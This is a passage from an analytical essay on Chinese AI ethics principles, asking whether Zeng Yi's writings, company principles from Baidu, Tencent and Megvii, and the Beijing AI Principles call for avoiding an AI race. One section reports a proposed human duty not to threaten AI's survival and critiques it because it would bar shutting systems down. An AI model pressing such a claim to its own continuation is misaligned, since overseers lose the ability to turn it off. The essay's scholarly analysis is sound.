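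The evidence is circumstantial because it depends on reading two documents together, and MERICS says only that the phrase "may" have this purpose. Zeng, who helped write the committee's principles, plainly did not want more monitoring everywhere. In his 2020 slides, he attacks cameras that read pupils' faces and emotions in classrooms, and imagines a child who grows up wanting to invent something "that will save us from AI Surveillance!" But even if Zeng meant partnership with machines, the ministry could still have liked the phrase because it sounded like social order.

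### From harmony to a society of nine life forms

Zeng's idea became much more ambitious after 2019. In the slides, he describes AI as a tool, a partner, or a competitor and enemy to people, and he seems to associate the hostile view with most Western countries. This is not very fair to the West, since IEEE and IBM saw AI as a tool. He also expected humans and machines to converge on "conscious living becomings", as people added technology to themselves and machines became more like people.

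The fullest statement is the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, which Zeng drafted with Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun no earlier than 2022. It describes an imagined society of at least nine forms of life: humans, animals, plants, AGI, superintelligence, people with technologically extended minds, digital copies of people, artificial animals and artificial plants. The list excludes ordinary machine intelligence, including most current AI, because the principles do not class it as alive.

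The document gives separate duties to AI and to humans, and it shows what the 2018 ideas of empathy, privacy and freedom from bias might involve:

| Matter | Duty of AGI and superintelligence | Duty of humans |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Match or surpass humans in empathy and altruism | Do nothing to other forms of life that humans would not want done to themselves |
| Privacy | Use private information only with explicit, informed consent | Respect AI's privacy unless it brings an actual challenge to human safety |
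| Bias | Interact with humans to remove bias and misunderstanding | Avoid prejudice against other higher intelligences |
| Survival | Protect itself without endangering humans or other intelligent beings | Do not threaten AI's survival for human benefit, except in the face of extreme existential risk |

The human duty of empathy extends the Confucian rule "do not impose on others what you do not want yourself" to machines. The duty about AI's survival is more contentious. People who worry about losing control of AI usually want to be able to switch a system off well before the danger becomes extreme, and the duty would forbid that if switching off one system counted as threatening AI as a group.

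The drafters' optimism depends on an argument about superintelligence, which they define as surpassing humans in every cognitive ability. They count social intelligence, including empathy and altruism, among these abilities, and conclude that a superintelligence will probably have more of both than people do. The argument is weak where it moves from ability to motive. A skilled fraudster understands very well what a victim feels and does not care. Similarly, an AI could be far better than people at recognising suffering without wanting to prevent it, and the definition doesn't determine whether developers will build one that does. The drafters seem to recognise this elsewhere, because they also want developers to build empathy into AI and want laws to constrain it.

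Zeng kept the ecological side of the idea. *Ethical Principles and Guidelines for Digital Technology* (2023), a draft from his International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, begins its list of values with "harmony and symbiosis" and treats life, the environment and ecosystems as a single whole. His later, undated slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, present a move from risk prevention, labelled "passive", to optimizing symbiosis, labelled "active". Race avoidance is a form of risk prevention, so it would belong to the passive part of his programme.

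### Whether harmony rules out a race

A state that races to AGI to dominate its rivals arguably breaks harmony among nations, even if its engineers skip no tests. Harmony forbids one member of a group to overpower the others. Zeng's explanation of symbiosis, in which life evolves in harmony "rather than competition", supports this reading.

But Confucius did not reject all competition. In the *Analects* he says that gentlemen do not compete, except perhaps in archery, where they bow before they shoot and drink together afterwards. Asilomar's Principle 5 similarly allows teams to compete as long as none of them cuts corners on safety. A government that wanted to lead the world in AI could therefore call its ambition harmonious if it competed courteously.

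The idea of harmony also doesn't include the central claim of race avoidance, that competition leads developers to neglect safety. Someone could value harmony deeply without ever having thought about developers skipping safety tests. Two hostile states could avoid a race without any harmony between them, through a treaty with strict inspections, much as hostile powers have limited their nuclear weapons. The long document on symbiosis has a principle on collaboration, but that principle concerns cooperation between humans and AI and doesn't mention companies or countries racing to build AI.

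Harmony could still make a race less dangerous. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams skimp less on safety when they feel less enmity, meaning they mind a rival's success less. Real harmony among nations would reduce that enmity. Harmony between people and machines, the kind Zeng had written about in most detail, would not change it.

When he did speak about rivalry between countries, he used a more practical argument. China Daily's *Zeng Yi* (2024) reports a seminar in Beijing at which he said that countries should work to prevent AI risks because each faces risks it cannot fully anticipate, and that this work was not a contest for international influence. A government could accept this argument out of self-interest, without believing in harmony.

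## Baidu, Tencent and Megvii: company principles and conduct

Avoiding a race is mainly the responsibility of the organisations that build AI, and in China many of these were companies. Three of them published ethical principles between May 2018 and July 2019. Baidu runs China's biggest search engine, Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat, and Megvii makes face recognition software. Like many Western developers, all three promised safety, human control and widely shared benefits. None promised to avoid a race, although Tencent praised the Asilomar principles.

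### Robin Li's four principles

Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, put forward four principles in May 2018. Baidu later gave an English version in a press release that finanzen.at carried. In slightly shortened form, the principles are:

1. AI should be "safe and controllable", which is the highest principle.
2. Innovation in AI should give people more equal access to technologies and abilities.
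3. The value of AI is in helping people learn and grow, not in surpassing and replacing them.
4. The ultimate ideal of AI is to bring people more freedom and possibilities.

The first principle probably draws more on Chinese government policy than on the Asilomar principles. In its 2017 plan, the State Council wanted to "ensure the safe, reliable and controllable development of AI", and Li's phrase is a shorter version of that. The second resembles the Asilomar principles on shared benefit, but equal access was also a familiar theme in Chinese policy.

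In the third principle, Li was describing where the value of AI lies, and he did not rule out any line of research. Taken literally, as a refusal to surpass and replace people, the principle would have ruled out building AGI, and therefore racing to build it first.

Privacy is missing from Li's list, which is odd given the timing. On March 26, 2018, he told a conference in Beijing that Chinese consumers would often let companies use some of their data in exchange for more convenient services. Pandaily's *Baidu CEO* (2018) reports that he also said companies must first protect consumers' privacy, but his remark still provoked an angry reaction on Chinese social media. Tencent's and Megvii's principles include data privacy and accountability. MERICS says all three companies' principles share these ideas, but both are hard to find in Li's four sentences.

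In March 2019 Li asked China's national political advisory body for government-led research on AI ethics. He said that the discussion had only just started, according to China Daily's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019). He wanted leading companies to take more responsibility for putting principles into practice, and more international exchange to reach a consensus. Gal notes that his proposal also called for sharing distinctly Chinese wisdom with foreign experts. This fits the official search for discourse power. Pony Ma, Tencent's chief executive, called for rules at the same meetings. The South China Morning Post's *China wants to make its own rules for AI ethics* reported that Li's proposal surprised some people because of what he had said about privacy the year before.

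The investment manager Federated Hermes began asking Baidu in 2019 to publish principles on AI, according to its *Baidu* (2025). Baidu printed Li's four principles in its 2020 report, set up a technology ethics committee in late 2023 and published a fuller set of "AI Ethics Measures" in August 2024, six years after Li first listed his principles. Federated Hermes then suggested that Baidu also describe uses of AI that it would refuse to pursue.

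### Tencent's ARCC framework

In late 2018 Pony Ma proposed that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Jason Si of Tencent's research institute formed the acronym ARCC from the English words and pronounced it "ark". He compared the framework to Noah's Ark, an "ethical ark" meant to keep AI development healthy. MERICS considered the framework the most detailed set of principles from any Chinese company up to 2021.

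In the full text by the Tencent Research Institute, "available" means that AI should reach as many people as possible, respect human dignity and rights, and treat people fairly. "Reliable" covers thorough testing, privacy and protection from cyberattacks. It also covers "political security", an official Chinese term that mainly means the security of Communist Party rule. Neither the Asilomar principles nor the OpenAI Charter has an equivalent. "Comprehensible" means that people should get an explanation of decisions that affect them and be able to challenge those decisions. "Controllable" means that humans keep effective control and that the benefits of AI substantially outweigh its risks.

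Under "controllable", Tencent also wrote about AGI and ASI, or artificial superintelligence. It said developers should ensure that any such system "serves the interests of humanity", and called this its precautionary principle. In environmental law, where the term comes from, precaution usually means acting against a serious danger before the evidence is conclusive. Tencent stated a goal but named no action to achieve it, whereas OpenAI had promised about eight months earlier to stop competing.

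Tencent presented the framework to foreign readers in the World Economic Forum's *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI*. The writer names the Asilomar principles among the notable early efforts to build an ethical framework for AI, and later calls them "well praised". The writer argues that AI's "sole purpose" should be the well-being of humanity as a whole, so that AI does not advance some people's interests over everyone else's. This cosmopolitan norm is close to Asilomar's Principle 23, on the common good. The writer also says that human beings must "always" be in charge.

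On AGI, the article is less cautious than the framework. It says that worries about human extinction should not "prevent us from pursuing a better future with new technologies", and that developers should take precautions against "foreseeable risks". But much of the worry about superintelligence is that its developers will not foresee what it does, so such precautions do not address the hardest part of the problem.

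The article comes near the subject of racing twice but never discusses companies that skip safety tests because a competitor is close behind. One passage says that AI development "should not be a secret undertaking by commercial companies". Openness could let rivals check each other's safety work, but the writer wanted it so that the public could give feedback. Another passage mentions efforts to get a United Nations convention on lethal autonomous weapons, the subject of Asilomar's principle on an arms race. The writer knew the Asilomar list, so leaving out racing between companies was probably a choice, though perhaps not a very deliberate one, since a short article can't cover all 23 principles.

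*Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), an international survey, found no sign that Tencent had an internal ethics board to review its AI work. Tencent now lists five principles, with "safety red lines" and a commitment to work with other companies on technical standards. The list has no clause on racing and no longer has one on AGI.

### Megvii's six principles

Megvii (2019) published its principles on July 8, 2019, under the headings integrity, human oversight, technical robustness and security, fairness and diversity, accountability, and data and privacy protection. Under these principles, people should be able to oversee AI's development and decisions, and to intervene if necessary. Under integrity, the company wrote, "we do not weaponize our technologies."

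Megvii said that it had developed the principles from its own management standards, but the headings are too similar to a European Union expert group's requirements for trustworthy AI to be a coincidence. The group had published its seven requirements three months earlier, including "human agency and oversight", "technical robustness and safety", "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", and "accountability". This similarity may help explain why Megvii left out racing. The European group was writing about products that people could trust, and none of its requirements covered racing.

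### Why safety and not race avoidance

| Theme | Baidu | Tencent | Megvii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | "Safe and controllable" AI as the highest principle | Thorough testing and protection from attack | Extensive testing, careful use and monitoring |
| Human control | AI should not replace people | Effective control by humans | People can oversee AI and intervene |
| Shared benefit | More equal access to technology | AI for as many people as possible | AI for all, regardless of age, gender or race |
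| AGI | Not mentioned | Should serve humanity | Not mentioned |
| Race avoidance | None | None | None |

A company can keep a safety promise by itself, and its customers may reward it, but race avoidance also requires its rivals to cooperate. Tencent and Baidu were both developing self-driving cars in 2018, and Tencent had driven its cars more than a thousand kilometres on a closed site before it got a licence for public roads in Shenzhen. Tencent could have doubled that distance and advertised the fact. To practise race avoidance, it would have had to agree with Baidu on a minimum distance and trust Baidu to keep to it. Few passengers would have chosen Tencent's car because of such an agreement, since Baidu's would have been equally safe.

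Politics and law both made it easier for a company to promise safety than to promise to hold back for a competitor. "Safe and controllable" was the government's own phrase, so a company took no risk by repeating it. A promise to hold back would have been much harder to reconcile with the State Council's plan for China to lead the world in AI. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also forbids competitors to agree to restrict the development of new technology or products, although it allows exemptions. An agreement on minimum safety tests might well have been lawful, but a company lawyer would probably have worried about a promise like OpenAI's to stop competing.

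Google and Microsoft also published AI principles in 2018 that didn't include race avoidance. OpenAI did include it, but in 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit with little to sell, writing about a technology that did not exist yet. The omission therefore seems to have more to do with selling products than with being Chinese.

Baidu arguably came closer to race avoidance in its conduct than in its principles. In July 2018 it published a safety report on its self-driving platform, Apollo, with recommended practices that other developers could use. MERICS reports that Baidu was also one of 11 international companies that jointly proposed a way to apply the car industry's existing safety standards to automated driving. This is roughly the cooperation between competitors on safety standards that Asilomar's Principle 5 describes. However, the car industry already had safety regulators, crash investigations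 and product recalls, and the cooperation didn't extend to AGI.

### Baidu in the Partnership on AI

In October 2018 Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, the American-led body that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had founded in 2016. Baidu's president, Ya-Qin Zhang, said that safety, fairness and transparency "should not be an afterthought". Terah Lyons, the partnership's executive director, said that any conversation about AI's future was incomplete without China.

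Baidu joined at an awkward time. CNN's *Silicon Valley is working with China to ease fears about AI* pointed out that the United States and China were fighting a trade war over technology, and that China banned some of Baidu's new partners. Membership committed Baidu to little. The partnership's three working groups, on jobs, safety-critical systems, and fairness and transparency, researched good practice, but members did not have to slow down or submit to inspection. Still, a group on safety-critical AI with both American and Chinese members was one of the few places where competitors from the two countries could have agreed on common tests.

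By June 2020 Baidu had left the partnership, which had planned to recruit more Chinese members but still had no others. Baidu gave cost as its reason. Lyons repeated this explanation, citing a weaker financial outlook, and said Baidu hoped to return in 2021. In a statement that IndiaAI quotes, Baidu said it shared the partnership's vision and was "in discussions about renewing our membership". It also told Federated Hermes in 2020 that it was an active participant and was working on case studies about fairness, but Federated Hermes does not give the month.

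The explanation is hard to accept in full. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* cites an estimate that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars for membership, and gives Baidu's 2019 revenue as $15.4 billion. A $300,000 fee would have been about one dollar in every 50,000 of that revenue. Experts suspected that worsening relations between the United States and China mattered more. The US government had put several Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist in October 2019 and tightened restrictions on the telecommunications company Huawei in 2020. The two governments were also arguing about Covid-19, Hong Kong and Xinjiang.

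The evidence for the political explanation is mostly timing, because neither Baidu nor the partnership publicly blamed politics. Both explanations could be true, since a company cutting costs looks for expenses that bring in little, and membership alongside American competitors was probably worth less to Baidu in 2020 than in 2018. Either way, one of the few institutional links between Chinese and American AI companies lasted less than two years.

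### Megvii's ethics committee

In August 2019, seven weeks after publishing its principles, Megvii applied to sell shares in Hong Kong. Its prospectus had a separate section on ethics. Dai's *China facial recognition unicorn Megvii pledges to guard against weaponisation of AI* describes a committee to oversee ethical issues and advise the board, and a procedure for employees to raise concerns with the committee in confidence. The chief executive, Yin Qi, told investors, "These are real policies, not mere words," but added that these were early days.

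On paper, Megvii's committee went further than anything Tencent or Baidu had at the time, and MERICS names Megvii as one of few Chinese companies to create one. The prospectus listed Emmanuel Lagarrigue, chief innovation officer of the French company Schneider Electric, as a member. But Lagarrigue told the surveillance industry publication IPVM that he had never joined. In IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), he says Megvii approached him in mid-2019 and he declined later that year, "before that committee was ever assembled".

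He did not give the month in which he declined, so Megvii may have listed him in the prospectus after he had already refused, or it may have told investors about a committee that did not yet exist before he declined. IPVM published no reply from Megvii on this point.

Megvii continued to cite the committee. Megvii (2019) reported that in December 2019 its president, Fu Yingbo, told a business summit of China, Japan and South Korea about the company's principles and its "robust system" for carrying them out. A later policy from Megvii (2022) says the committee takes "the form of an independent external consultant" and works with management. MERICS could not tell whether the committee had changed anything. A published case of the committee stopping a sale or altering a product would show that it had, but none seems to exist.

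### Face recognition in Xinjiang

The most serious criticism of Chinese company ethics concerns surveillance. In Xinjiang, in north-western China, the authorities have held at least a million Muslims, most of them Uyghurs, in detention camps. MERICS contrasts companies' pledges with their sales of face recognition and ethnic analysis to the police. It names Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk among the companies that reports have linked to software for tracking minorities. The government is often a major customer and also decides who receives policy support, so a company that refused its business could lose both sales and support. MERICS adds that many companies don't seem to find this work troubling.

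In 2019 Human Rights Watch published a report on a Xinjiang police app that contained code from Megvii's Face++ platform. It later issued a correction saying that Megvii "seems not to have collaborated" on the app, Dai reported. Megvii said it did not know why its code was there. According to BloombergQuint's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police*, Human Rights Watch stood by the report's main argument and thought its recommendations applied to any company selling security technology in Xinjiang.

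IPVM has stronger evidence. It found a confidential Huawei report from January 2018 on a test of Megvii's software with Huawei's video system. The report lists "Uyghur alert" among the software's basic functions and records that Megvii passed. Huawei told IPVM that this was "simply a test" with no real-world use, and removed the report from its website. Megvii replied that its products "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", but would not discuss the report on the record. China's foreign ministry called the story slander.

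The test took place 18 months before Megvii published its principles, so it can't show that the company broke them, but it does show a gap in them. Megvii told developers to minimise "systematic biases". Software that recognised Uyghurs with perfect accuracy would have no such bias in the statistical sense, and it would be more useful to a persecutor than software that made mistakes. The promise not to weaponise technology doesn't clearly cover a police alarm either.

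Quartz's *Chinese AI startup Megvii files for Hong Kong listing amid protests* reports that Megvii also required customers to promise not to use its technology to infringe human rights. This promise could restrain a private customer, but it would do little to restrain the police in Xinjiang, because the Chinese government denies violating human rights there.

MERICS explains why Chinese officials need not see a contradiction between ethical principles and surveillance. The Party considers security and stability the highest collective goods and ranks them above individual privacy, so it sees protecting most citizens from harmful AI as compatible with using AI against a minority it describes as a terrorist threat. A foreign reader therefore can't infer much about a company's conduct from the word "safe" in its principles.

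*From What to How* (2019) argues that because ethical principles have no legal force, any company or country can replace them with others when that is convenient or helps it compete. The paper also warns of "ethics bluewashing", which roughly means making ethical claims to look good.

### The Entity List decision of October 2019

On October 7, 2019, the US Commerce Department announced it would add 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which lists foreign bodies that need special permission to receive American technology. Twenty were police bodies and related institutions in Xinjiang. The other eight were companies: Dahua, Hikvision, iFlytek, Megvii, Meiya Pico, SenseTime, Yitu and Yixin. The additions did not include Baidu or Tencent.

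The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), took effect two days later. It links all 28 to repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. Suppliers now needed a licence to send them any item covered by US export rules, and for most items the default would be refusal. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *US government adds 28 Chinese entities associated with human rights violations*, thought this was the first time the bureau had used the list against companies over human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve goods covered by its export rules.

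The decision is limited evidence about any one company. Officials needed only "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation had acted, or might act, against American foreign policy, and they gave one reason for all 28 without setting out the facts about each. Caixin Global's *Chinese companies protest inclusion in US export blacklist* (2019) reports Megvii's protest that Washington had targeted it "without any evidence". Megvii told Fortune (2019) that about 1 percent of its revenue in 2018 came from projects in Xinjiang, and none in the first half of 2019. In another statement reported by Fortune (2019), it cited the Human Rights Watch correction. The revenue figures indicate the size of Megvii's business in Xinjiang, but not what the projects there were, and they leave out sales of its software to police elsewhere in China.

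Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras, argued that the decision would discourage companies from talking to the US government about human rights. Geng Shuang, a foreign ministry spokesman, denied that Xinjiang had any human rights problem and accused Washington of inventing an excuse to interfere. When reporters asked about retaliation, the ministry answered "stay tuned", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech champions denounce US blacklisting*.

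The companies expected little immediate damage. TechNode's *China closes ranks as AI firms join Huawei on US blacklist* (2019) noted that Megvii earned less than 5 percent of its revenue abroad in the first half of 2019. Access to chips was a bigger concern. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected Chinese reactions, in which some commentators admitted that the companies depended on specialised American chips. In one post, the newspaper Securities Times concluded that China had "only one way to go", which was to develop its own advanced AI chips. Tie Liu, a technology commentator, expected a "very painful" adjustment that would eventually help Chinese chipmakers. The blacklisting, which Washington justified on human rights grounds, therefore gave Chinese companies another reason to treat AI as a national contest.

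Each side distrusted the other's ethics. Weeks after the Entity List decision, an advisory board to the US Defense Department proposed ethical principles for military AI. A columnist in a Chinese city newspaper, cited by CSET, called them "false ethics" because they allowed lethal AI weapons with almost no regard for the people such weapons would be used on.

The decision also made scientific cooperation harder. Analysts in China Daily's *Blacklisting of Chinese tech companies slammed* predicted that it would hamper cross-border work on AI. China Daily is state-owned, but TechNode independently reported that foreign universities were reconsidering their partnerships with Chinese AI companies. Rutgers University had already cut ties with iFlytek, and MIT had begun to review its partnership with the company in June. The decision also put SenseTime on the Entity List, nine months after Tse had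 cited its partnership with MIT as a precedent for joint research on AI safety.

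## The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019

On May 25, 2019, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) led a group of Beijing research institutes in releasing 15 principles for AI. One principle is to cooperate "so as to avoid malicious AI race", a version of race avoidance. Baidu, Tencent and Megvii left race avoidance out of their own principles.

### Drafting and release

Yi Zeng led the drafting, five months after publishing his comparison of 27 earlier sets of principles. Gal's essay for Nesta describes a consultation among several kinds of organisation, backed by the science ministry. Nobody seems to have published drafts or comments from it, so it is not known who wrote the race clause.

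The title can mislead, because journalists often write "Beijing" when they mean the Chinese government. TechNode pointed out that the State Council had neither written nor endorsed the principles, although the science ministry had very likely approved them for publication. According to *China develops ethical guidelines for AI use*, an article by the German trade fair Hannover Messe, the ministry and the city government commissioned the code. But MIT Technology Review, which the article cites, described the two bodies only as backers of BAAI. Official backing is a good reason to think the government did not object to the race clause, but it doesn't mean any ministry promised to follow it.

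Sources also disagree about the release date. TechNode and DigiChina give May 28, perhaps because BAAI posted the English text online that day. The earlier date is safer, since the state news agency reported the release on May 26.

### Whether Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent endorsed the principles

The evidence supports a weaker connection between the principles and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent than the endorsement many foreign readers heard about. An endorsement would have meant that Baidu and Tencent accepted a clause against racing that neither had put in its own principles.

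Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) lists the endorsers as BAAI, Peking and Tsinghua universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an "AI industrial league" whose members include Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Zeng's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance gives nearly the same list, but it identifies the league as the Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance (AITISA) and names no individual companies. AITISA is easily confused with the AIIA, a separate alliance led by an institute of the industry ministry.

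Other writers shortened the description by leaving out the league. TechNode's article and Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles* describe the companies themselves as endorsers. Packt Hub, a technology publisher's news site, reported that BAAI had developed the principles in collaboration with the companies, and the Hannover Messe article says they were involved in the drafting. The international law firm CMS kept the league in *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019), as did Jack Clark, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, in his newsletter.

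On this evidence, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent endorsed the Beijing AI Principles only through AITISA. The centre's list names the alliance but not the three companies, which would be an odd omission if they had signed too, because they are among China's most famous. The list ends with "etc.", however, so a company could have signed separately, and companies may well have commented on drafts.

The difference matters because a company can join an alliance for its contacts or its technical standards work without its managers reading everything the alliance signs. A signature from Baidu would at least have shown that somebody there accepted the race clause. AITISA could not decide how long Baidu tested a system before releasing it.

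### The seven principles on research and development

Of the 15 principles, seven cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance. The preamble expresses the hope that AI will support "a community of common destiny" and benefit both humanity and nature. The Chinese government uses the quoted phrase in its diplomacy, and the inclusion of nature fits Zeng's view that "human-centered" ethics is too narrow.

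Under the first two principles, "Do Good" and "For Humanity", AI should benefit all people and the environment, and its developers should respect human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights. The corresponding principle in the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar list, number 11, covers dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. The Beijing principles therefore added privacy and autonomy and dropped cultural diversity, which is perhaps the opposite of what a reader expecting "Chinese values" would predict.

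"For Humanity" also has an awkward but very broad sentence: "AI should not be used to against, utilize or harm human beings." Taken literally, this rules out all AI weapons, whereas Asilomar's Principle 18 opposes only an arms race in autonomous weapons. But the Beijing AI Principles never mention weapons, and a ban on "utilizing" people could also cover an app that exploits its users' habits to sell advertising. The drafters probably did not intend either result.

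The next three principles are "Be Responsible", "Control Risks" and "Be Ethical". Developers should consider the ethical, legal and social risks of their products and take "concrete actions" to reduce them. They should keep making their systems more robust, reliable and controllable, make AI "as fair as possible", and make it easier to explain, trace and audit. These principles call for steady improvement but set no minimum standard. A developer could claim to comply by testing a little more than it did last year, even if its testing was still far from adequate.

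Under "Be Diverse and Inclusive", AI should benefit "as many people as possible". Asilomar's Principle 14 uses the same phrase, but it is so common that the match is poor evidence of copying. The Beijing AI Principles add a special concern for people whom AI developers might neglect.

"Open and Share", the seventh principle, encourages open AI platforms to prevent monopolies over data and platforms, spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible, and give different regions and industries equal opportunities to develop. The concern about monopolies is interesting because the alliance that endorsed the text involved Alibaba and Tencent, which ran some of China's largest platforms.

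This principle could affect a race in opposite ways. Sharing the benefits of AI might halve the enmity between two completely hostile teams, which would make them fully safe in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. But open platforms also make the race closer by helping weaker teams catch up. If they halve the range of capability as well, the safety level drops back to 0.5 and half of the races end in disaster. If equal opportunities then bring in two more teams, the safety level falls to 0.25 and three in four races end in disaster.

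The model is very simple, and the Beijing AI Principles were presumably written with market power in mind rather than AGI. Still, one sentence of the Principles recommends sharing both benefits and capabilities, which are different policies, and only sharing benefits clearly makes a race safer.

### Use, jobs and long-term planning

The three principles on use are the most concrete. Users should know enough about an AI system to operate it as its designers intended. The people it affects should give informed consent, and there should be a way to withdraw data or services when something unexpected happens. These people should also receive training to help them adapt to AI psychologically, emotionally and technically. The Asilomar principles include one on people's control of their data, but none on emotional adjustment.

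The first of the five governance principles, on employment, recommends "a cautious attitude" towards promoting AI applications that could have huge effects on jobs. This is the closest the Beijing AI Principles come to calling for a slowdown, and the reason is unemployment rather than safety.

"Adaptation and Moderation" calls for moderation in governance rather than by developers. Rules should match the current state of AI, partly so that they don't hinder its "proper utilization". "Subdivision and Implementation" calls for more detailed guidelines for particular fields, so the drafters regarded the 15 principles as incomplete.

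The last principle, "Long-term Planning", encourages continuous research on the potential risks of "Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". Augmented intelligence usually means technology that extends people's own thinking. The principle also calls for considering "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial to society and nature. It treats AGI and superintelligence as proper subjects for research, as Zeng had recommended in his comparison.

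The signers at Asilomar demanded more on the same subject:

| Matter | Asilomar principles | Beijing "Long-term Planning" |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Planning and mitigation "must" match the expected impact | Research on potential risks "should be encouraged" |
| AI that improves or copies itself | "Must" be under strict safety and control measures | Not mentioned |
| Purpose of superintelligence | Only for widely shared ideals and all humanity, not "one state or organization" | AI should always be beneficial to society and nature |

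The last row matters most for race avoidance. Asilomar's Principle 23 sets a condition for building superintelligence at all, which a state would plainly break by building it for its own advantage. Under the Beijing principle, that state could argue that its superintelligence would benefit society and nature once it had won the race.

The Beijing AI Principles also treat AGI and racing separately. AGI is in the fifteenth principle and the race is in the twelfth, and neither refers to the other, so a reader could reasonably think the race clause is about ordinary commercial AI. OpenAI's Charter connects the two because OpenAI feared a race in the last stage of AGI development, when mistakes could be most serious.

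### The race clause and Asilomar's Principle 5

The twelfth principle, "Harmony and Cooperation", is to cooperate actively to build a "global and comprehensive AI governance ecosystem" across disciplines, sectors, organisations and regions. The ecosystem's purposes are to avoid a "malicious AI race", to share experience of governing AI, and to cope jointly with AI's effects in the spirit of Zeng's "optimizing symbiosis".

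| Question | Asilomar Principle 5 | Beijing "Harmony and Cooperation" |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act? | "Teams developing AI systems" | Nobody in particular |
| What should they avoid? | "Corner-cutting on safety standards" | "Malicious AI race" |
| By what means? | Active cooperation between the teams | A global system of governance across fields and organisations |
| For what reason? | To protect safety | None given for avoiding a race |
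| Does it cover states? | No | Not by name, but "global" implies them |

The Beijing AI Principles state that "cooperation should be actively developed" without specifying who should develop it, so any developer can agree and still wait for others to act. This is a real weakness compared with Asilomar Principle 5, which applies to people who could propose a common test to a competitor.

The change of means also shifts responsibility. The Asilomar principle is listed under "Research Issues", and it made competitors responsible for cooperating directly. The Beijing clause is listed under governance, where the natural participants are officials, scholars and standards bodies. They may be better placed than engineers to stop a race between countries, but they do not test the systems themselves, and a developer can cut corners for months before any of them notice.

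The Beijing text is weakest in explaining why a race should be avoided. In 2017, Conn explained Asilomar's Principle 5 by noting that whoever makes a breakthrough first gets the money, prestige and market power, so developers have plenty of incentive to hurry. The principle itself adds that developers in a hurry may neglect safety. The Beijing text calls for safer systems under "Control Risks" and opposes a race under "Harmony and Cooperation", but does not state that a race could make systems less safe. Zeng's earlier comparison of principles had also separated the two, classing Asilomar's references to a race under collaboration rather than safety.

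The Beijing clause goes further than Principle 5 in involving states, since a "global" system of AI governance is hard to imagine without governments. Zeng was more explicit when he told Xinhua he hoped for "in-depth cooperation between and among different organizations, institutions, and countries". Much of the fear of an AI race in 2019 was about the United States and China, so including states was useful, even though no government had agreed to the clause.

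### What "malicious" means

The Beijing AI Principles also exist in Chinese. The blogger greentfrapp worked from that version in *Beijing's AI Principles* and found no significant difference from the English "except for some mistranslations", which the post does not list. Searches turned up no copy of the Chinese text, so the word it uses for "malicious" can only be inferred.

The original Chinese phrase was most likely 恶意竞争 (*eyi jingzheng*), which is common in Chinese business. *Eyi* means ill intent, and the phrase covers conduct such as selling below cost to ruin a rival or spreading false stories about its products. If so, the translator chose the word "race", and a Chinese reader would have seen a warning about unfair competition that did not clearly evoke an arms race.

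It would also make the Beijing wording oddly close to the Chinese heading of Asilomar's Principle 5, 避免竞争 ("avoiding competition"). That heading seems to forbid all competition, and adding "malicious" would fix this. But both words in the heading are so common that a drafter could easily have written the same phrase without having seen it.

Another candidate, 恶性竞争 (*exing jingzheng*, "vicious competition"), differs by one character. *Exing* describes how something develops, not what anyone intends, and doctors use it for malignant tumours. In business, the phrase often refers to price wars in which every company loses money but none dares to stop first, which is very close to the situation that worried OpenAI. *Eyi* matches "malicious" more directly, although "malicious" would be an understandable slip for "malignant".

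The choice between the two phrases changes which conduct the clause condemns:

| Case | Asilomar Principle 5 | Beijing clause, if the problem is ill intent | Beijing clause, if the problem is a vicious spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories compete hard and finish every safety test | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Two laboratories with no ill will skip tests because each fears losing | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
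| A laboratory steals a rival's designs but tests its own system fully | Allowed | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| A government races to dominate others, and its laboratories finish every test | Allowed | Forbidden | Unclear |

Race avoidance is meant to prevent developers from releasing dangerous systems too early, which can happen without malice in the usual models of an AI race. If "malicious" refers to intent, the Beijing clause covers theft and attempts at domination, which are also worth preventing, but not these early releases.

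The clause on "malicious" AI racing probably condemns a bad kind of racing, not the ordinary kind. The drafters opposed monopolies, which normally means wanting some competition. Three weeks after the Principles were published, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (2019), which included Zeng, encouraged "open and orderly competition" (开放有序竞争). The State Council also wanted China to lead the world in AI. "Malicious" could instead describe all AI racing, just as "avoid deadly floods" doesn't imply that some floods are harmless. Zeng's contrast between harmony and competition gives this reading some support.

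In October 2023 Zeng signed a joint statement with clearer wording, alongside Chinese and Western scientists at Ditchley Park in England. Tsinghua AIR, an AI institute at Tsinghua University, published it in Chinese. In that version, *eyi* ("malicious") describes people who might misuse AI, while the competition is 鲁莽 (*lumang*, "reckless"). "Reckless" fits developers who skip tests much better than "malicious" does. The signers were also clear about who should restrain the competition, giving that responsibility to governments, especially those leading in AI. Zeng was one of many signers, though, so the later wording is not good evidence of what he meant in 2019.

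### A definition, a test and a duty

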